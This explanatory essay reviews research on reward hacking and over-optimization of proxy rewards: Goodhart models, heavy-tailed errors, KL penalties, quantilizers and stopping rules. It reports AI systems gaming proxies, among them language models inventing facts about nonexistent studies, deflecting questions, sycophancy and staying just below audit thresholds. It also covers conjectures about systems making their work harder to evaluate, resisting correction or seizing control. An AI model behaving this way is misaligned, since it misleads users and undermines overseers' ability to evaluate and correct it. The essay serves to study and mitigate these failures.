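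In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. In their example, a recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, while its designers also care about diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total utility rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from the attributes its reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set, and a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below that level. The competition for resources produces the turning point that the linear example lacked. The theorem covers optimization without end, so a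 developer cannot use it to predict how soon the decline begins.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict which qualities will suffer. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to evaluation, and that it has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation. The system behaves as if a dimension with true weight w and evaluation weight r had weight λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)w if it does not. λ is the share of behaviour that the evaluation drives, and the rest reflects the developer's real aims, as far as the system has absorbed them.

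One paper proves that the system puts less than the ideal effort into every unevaluated dimension, unless the ideal is zero. The paper acknowledges that this is Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion in a new setting. It adds a distortion index, the ratio of a dimension's effective weight to its true weight. A developer can often compute the evaluation weights by measuring how the reward model's score changes with each dimension. An index that is high for pleasing the user and low for accuracy would predict sycophancy. The true weights still have to come from experts or users.

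The index works as a ranking of dimensions that are equally valuable and equally easy to improve. But a dimension with an index below 1 can get too much effort, contrary to Wang and Huang's further claim that it gets too little. For example, if two equally valuable dimensions each have quality equal to the square root of effort, evaluation covers the first with r = 0.9, and λ is ½, then the first dimension's index is 0.95. Its share of effort still rises from the ideal 50% to 78%, because the other index is only 0.5. The loss of true value is 4.5%, so distortion can be small even when it is inevitable.

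A second result concerns systems that use tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds a dimension of quality, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation team that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only about 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Their first result does not establish their further conclusion that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, and their model contains counterexamples. If the square-root example is extended to 100 equally valuable dimensions, with one evaluated, the loss falls to 0.4%, because the single overrated dimension attracts little of the total effort.

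They also count a reward model that outputs one number as covering one dimension, which is questionable because a single number can depend on every quality. A number that weighted all the qualities in proportion to their value would be a perfect proxy. Their model also doesn't show how strongly to optimize. Its loss is zero at λ = 0, where the system already shares the developer's aims, so evaluation only does harm.

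Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system might begin to spend effort making its work harder to evaluate, and that the developer might then become worse off as the system becomes more capable.

### An agent without a wage

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentive design suits AI at all. Performance pay relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and giving it to them could create the conflicts of interest that incentives are meant to solve. He adds that the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence rather than shirking, as when a customer service system misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case.

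The first point applies more to paying a finished system than to training one. In training, the reward determines which behaviour becomes more common; the system does not weigh it against comfort, as a worker might weigh income. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly distinguish human agents, who arrive with their own goals, from AI systems, whose goals are set by their designers. They still expect conflict whenever the stated reward differs from what people want.

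The point about competence has a mathematical counterpart. A small increase in b raises the average score in proportion to the variance of scores among the system's current answers, so a stronger incentive achieves nothing if all its answers are equally bad. If the base policy gives the right answer once in a million attempts, and that answer scores one point more than any other, b has to be about 13.8 before the system gives it half the time. An incentive that strong also multiplies the odds of an answer by a million if the reward model overrates it by one point. Teaching the system to produce good answers some other way, such as from worked examples, would be safer.

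The economic models seldom cover agents more capable than their principals. They also usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they are of little help to a developer worried about a harmful strategy she has not thought of.

Developers might at least train AIs to be risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value extra money or computing power less the more they have, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to improve safety, because an AI with unwanted goals might then prefer modest, reliable pay to a risky attempt to seize control. At the paper's example level of risk aversion, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. In early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though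 imperfectly, to very high stakes.

The recommended form is constant absolute risk aversion, the same assumption that produced the noise term ½rb²σ² in the original derivation. Paying such an AI by a noisy measure would therefore seem to bring that term back, although Forethought does not draw this conclusion. At the example level of risk aversion, where r is 0.01 per dollar, normally distributed pay with a standard deviation of $20 would be worth $2 less to the AI than its average. With a standard deviation of $200, it would be worth $200 less.

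Two parts of the proposal weaken this inference. First, Forethought suggests that developers could train AIs to work equally hard however much they already have, without the human reluctance to exert effort. If effort were no burden to the AI, a tiny b would be enough to motivate it, and the cost of risk, which grows with b², would almost vanish. Second, the proposal would pay AIs during training in a way that cancels their aversion to noisy rewards. Pay rises faster than the reward, by just enough to offset the falling value of each extra dollar. For example, a reward of ½ could earn the AI about $29 and a reward of 1 about $69. The AI would then be indifferent between a certain reward of ½ and an even chance of 0 or 1, so noise in the reward would not matter to it. Noise would matter again if a developer paid the AI a fixed amount per unit of the measure, as employers do with a commission.

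## Where optimizing a proxy starts to do harm, and how to stop short of it

For a risk-neutral system that needs no wage, the main reason to limit how hard it optimizes a proxy is over-optimization, the stage at which true value falls while the proxy still rises. An imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily lead to this stage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true value may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

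Under the KL penalty, the turning point has an exact condition. Differentiating the average true value V of the best policy, which weights each answer by e^(bR), gives

dE[V]/db = Cov(R, V)

where R is the score and the covariance is over the answers the system gives at incentive strength b. True value rises while the higher-scoring of those answers tend to be better, and falls once they tend to be worse. Checking a proxy on the base policy's answers settles only the direction of the first step. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows how a proxy that is inaccurate among the best answers can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then fail badly as the divergence grows.

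### Extreme errors

Suppose the score is true value V plus an independent error X, and the developer optimizes the score at strength b. If the average of e^(bX) is finite, it cancels out of the calculation of average true value. The result is the same as if the developer had optimized V itself at strength b, so average true value never falls as b increases. When the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, the average of e^(bX) is infinite for every positive b.

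The same distinction matters when a developer keeps only answers that score above some threshold. If errors follow a normal distribution, an error above five standard deviations is about 100 times rarer than one above four, so a very high score usually combines a good answer with an error in its favor. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³, an error above 2,000 is only eight times rarer than one above 1,000, and a very high score almost certainly comes from an extreme error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average true value of the selected answers returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value, the average cannot fall below that level, because a better answer is always at least as likely to pass the threshold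 as a worse one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases:

| True value | Independent error | True value as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the starting average |
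| Power law | Power law | Depends on which tail is heavier |

For power-law errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and value. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about the top half, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, since in one of their examples where true value also follows a power law, the harm appears only around the top one in four million, while the rule would put it near one in 256.

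### Errors that depend on value

True value and measurement error are rarely independent. For example, an answer that cites an invented study may score well because the citation makes it look thorough, so the invented study increases the error while lowering the answer's true value.

Dependence is harmless in some cases. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the selection formula to normally distributed values and errors with covariance c. Answers that score above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

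m(σV² + c)/(σV² + σε² + 2c)

This keeps rising with m as long as σV² + c is positive, which is always so when value varies more than error.

Other kinds of dependence are worse, even with light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The proxy is exact for the best answers, but a very high score nearly always comes from a mediocre answer with a large error. As selection becomes more extreme, average true value approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because answers with true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. Selection still cannot push the average any higher. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which true value falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value. This happens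 because the error's tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes, so extreme selection favors them.

Competition for limited resources, which produced the turning point in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, can cause harm without extreme errors. Suppose a system has one hour to divide between checking facts and polishing prose. True value equals the hours spent checking, but the proxy gives 2 points per hour of checking and 3 per hour of polishing. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase both in the ratio 2 to 3, until the hour is full at 0.4 hours of checking and 0.6 of polishing. True value has then risen to 0.4. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by replacing checking with polishing. If it replaces all of it, the proxy rises from 2.6 to 3 and true value falls from 0.4 to 0.

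*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains over-optimization geometrically. Training first moves in a direction that suits both the proxy and the true reward, then hits a boundary of what is possible and turns. In simulations on small grids, trees and random environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

### Measured turning points in language models

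Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxies on its preferences, and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. The decline was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

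Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and his co-authors observed to dependence between error and value. Heavy tails may not be the cause, because Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models' scores for text written by a language model looked approximately normally distributed.

More recent experiments often show a plateau in true quality. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps and measured true quality as the average score from two larger reward models. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain was not matched by a gain in true quality, but true quality mostly levelled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 and showed no significant drop afterwards. These runs used a KL coefficient of β = 0.005. When the researchers lowered it to 0.001, quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below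 its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at 0.01 and 0.05. These comparisons fit the expected pattern but come from very few runs.

A flat average can hide large losses. One proxy in Wang and colleagues' experiments rewarded confident detail, and the systems trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws or towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Systems trained on the other proxy learned to deflect, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. One of them answered 35% of factual questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards.

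Picking the best of n samples is easier to study than training because its KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 4.5 at n = 256. It is also a fair stand-in for training because *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that it comes close to the highest reward possible at each divergence.

Better reward models appear to delay the turning point. In tests on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the improved reward model in *APLOT* (2025) kept the gold score rising across the whole range of n. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested up to n = 405. The answers chosen by the standard reward model had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores, while those chosen by an improved version had the highest gold scores. Both papers tested their own methods and used another reward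 model to judge the results, so they show a later turning point by that measure but cannot show that none exists. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models and a better reward each reduced reward hacking, but the rate was still 11.9% with the best combination, at 32 billion parameters.

More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The gain in gold score grew roughly as

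√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Past that point, a larger K has nothing more to find. Each additional unit of K therefore requires about 2.7 times as much data. The law tells a developer how K should grow with her data, but its starting level depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to another, which she would have to estimate.

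### The KL penalty

Mild optimization means deliberately stopping short of maximizing the proxy. The most common method is a KL penalty, but it can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. In the error distribution from before, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, raises the average score by about 15 at a divergence of only 0.15. A policy that instead gives answers with errors above a million, once in 100,000 times, raises the score just as much at a divergence of 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed score, so no penalty coefficient is large enough to prevent it.

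Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. When they searched one reward model for high-scoring strings, using the best one 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and increased the reward by less than 0.03. Capping the reward removes the problem but can create another when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a capped reward gives a trading system no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

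With light-tailed errors, the developer still has to decide how much true value a unit of divergence is worth, and the tuned model keeps some of the base policy's faults. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, describe a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1 and the user's exact values as the reward, the neutral reply reaches only 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Because the proxy is perfect in this case, the whole shortfall comes from the limit on optimization. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises the neutral reply's share to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

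### Early stopping

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a developer who can bound how far her proxy is from the true objective. They represent each objective as a vector and measure how much two objectives disagree by the angle between their vectors. If the true objective lies within an angle θ of the proxy, she should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. Beyond that point, further optimization would start to reduce at least one objective within θ of the proxy.

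In the one-hour example, the proxy vector (2, 3) has length 3.6 and lies 56 degrees from the true objective, so the cutoff is 3. The proxy gains 3.6 per unit until the hour is full and 0.7 per unit afterwards, which is below the cutoff, so training stops at the corner, where true value peaks. The rule would stop there for any bound on the angle between about 11 and 90 degrees, so a rough estimate is enough here.

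Stopping early can lose true reward. An objective that values only polishing also lies within 56 degrees of the proxy, and if it had been the true objective, stopping would have left its value at 0.6 instead of 1. In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also fails if the angle between the proxy and the true objective exceeds the bound. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating that angle from expert judgements of true reward, when these are available.

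### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed another limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer samples at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the base policy's behaviour. No answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q, however the errors are distributed. At q = 1%, the one-in-a-billion answers that the KL penalty failed to prevent would appear at most once in ten million. Picking the best of n samples has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

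To set q, the developer needs to know how much harm the base policy does. If it causes one serious error in 10,000 answers and she will accept one in 100, q can be as low as 1%. Estimating the rate of very rare harms takes many samples, and the guarantee offers little protection if the base policy is already dangerous. The guarantee also has to cover the whole task, because an agent that quantilizes each of 20 steps separately at q = ½ could make a harmful sequence about a million times as likely as under the base policy.

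The same bound also limits how often good behaviour can occur. At q = 1%, a correct answer that the base policy gives once in a million attempts can appear at most once in 10,000. Quantilizers therefore suit systems that already do the job fairly well, and are of little use for finding solutions that the base policy almost never produces.

### Can anyone find the right strength in advance?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent whose designer fixes a proxy beforehand that rewards only outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, set no higher than what the best policy could achieve with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. To keep a fully capable agent above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least D/p units of information about the true objective. Here p is the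 highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. D grows as the value of optimizing an arbitrary goal shrinks relative to the threshold.

How prohibitive this is depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary goal worth 0.001 and p of one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not out of reach. Marklund and colleagues expect the designer to need far more information. In their example of a coding agent, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the others. An extension allows generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but not between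 groups.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some strength of optimization do better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the equally promising uninformed policies actually differ in value. This is because, by the covariance formula, true value rises as b increases from 0 if proxy and value have any positive covariance, so a small enough step must help. But the theorem doesn't determine how large a step is too large.

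Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand where optimization turns harmful. Whether it does depends on the tail of the error, which developers cannot measure because they cannot write down the true goal. The paper therefore calls for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. The two papers are compatible, since a best strength of optimization can exist even if nobody can locate it. But if the point where harm begins is unknown, so is the size of a sufficient margin, which means the argument supports having a limit but does not help to set one.

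A developer might instead watch for the turning point during training by asking experts whether the system's higher-scoring answers are still better. This requires that experts can judge the answers and that the developer can undo a mistake. Maier and colleagues doubt that mistakes can be undone with highly capable agents, which they expect to resist correction under strong optimization.

Another response is to keep improving the proxy. Marklund and colleagues note that their catastrophe result assumes a fixed objective, and suggest that agents could ask questions and learn from feedback as they work. The evidence so far is mixed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, but with diminishing gains. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested random audits, which replaced the proxy score with the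 gold score and fined answers that the proxy had overrated. With the expected fine held constant, raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the system's win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. When a fixed rule selected suspicious answers for audit, there were early signs that systems learned to stay just below the threshold.

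A developer can also optimize for the worst case over all the objectives she considers plausible. For objectives within an angle θ of the proxy, Karwowski and colleagues show that this means maximizing

(behaviour along the proxy) − tan θ × (behaviour at right angles to it)

In the one-hour example, this method again gives 0.4 hours of checking and 0.6 hours of polishing for any θ between about 11 and 90 degrees. Unlike early stopping, it can produce any policy, including ones that ordinary training would never pass through. It still requires a bound on how wrong the proxy might be, and it protects only against objectives within that bound.
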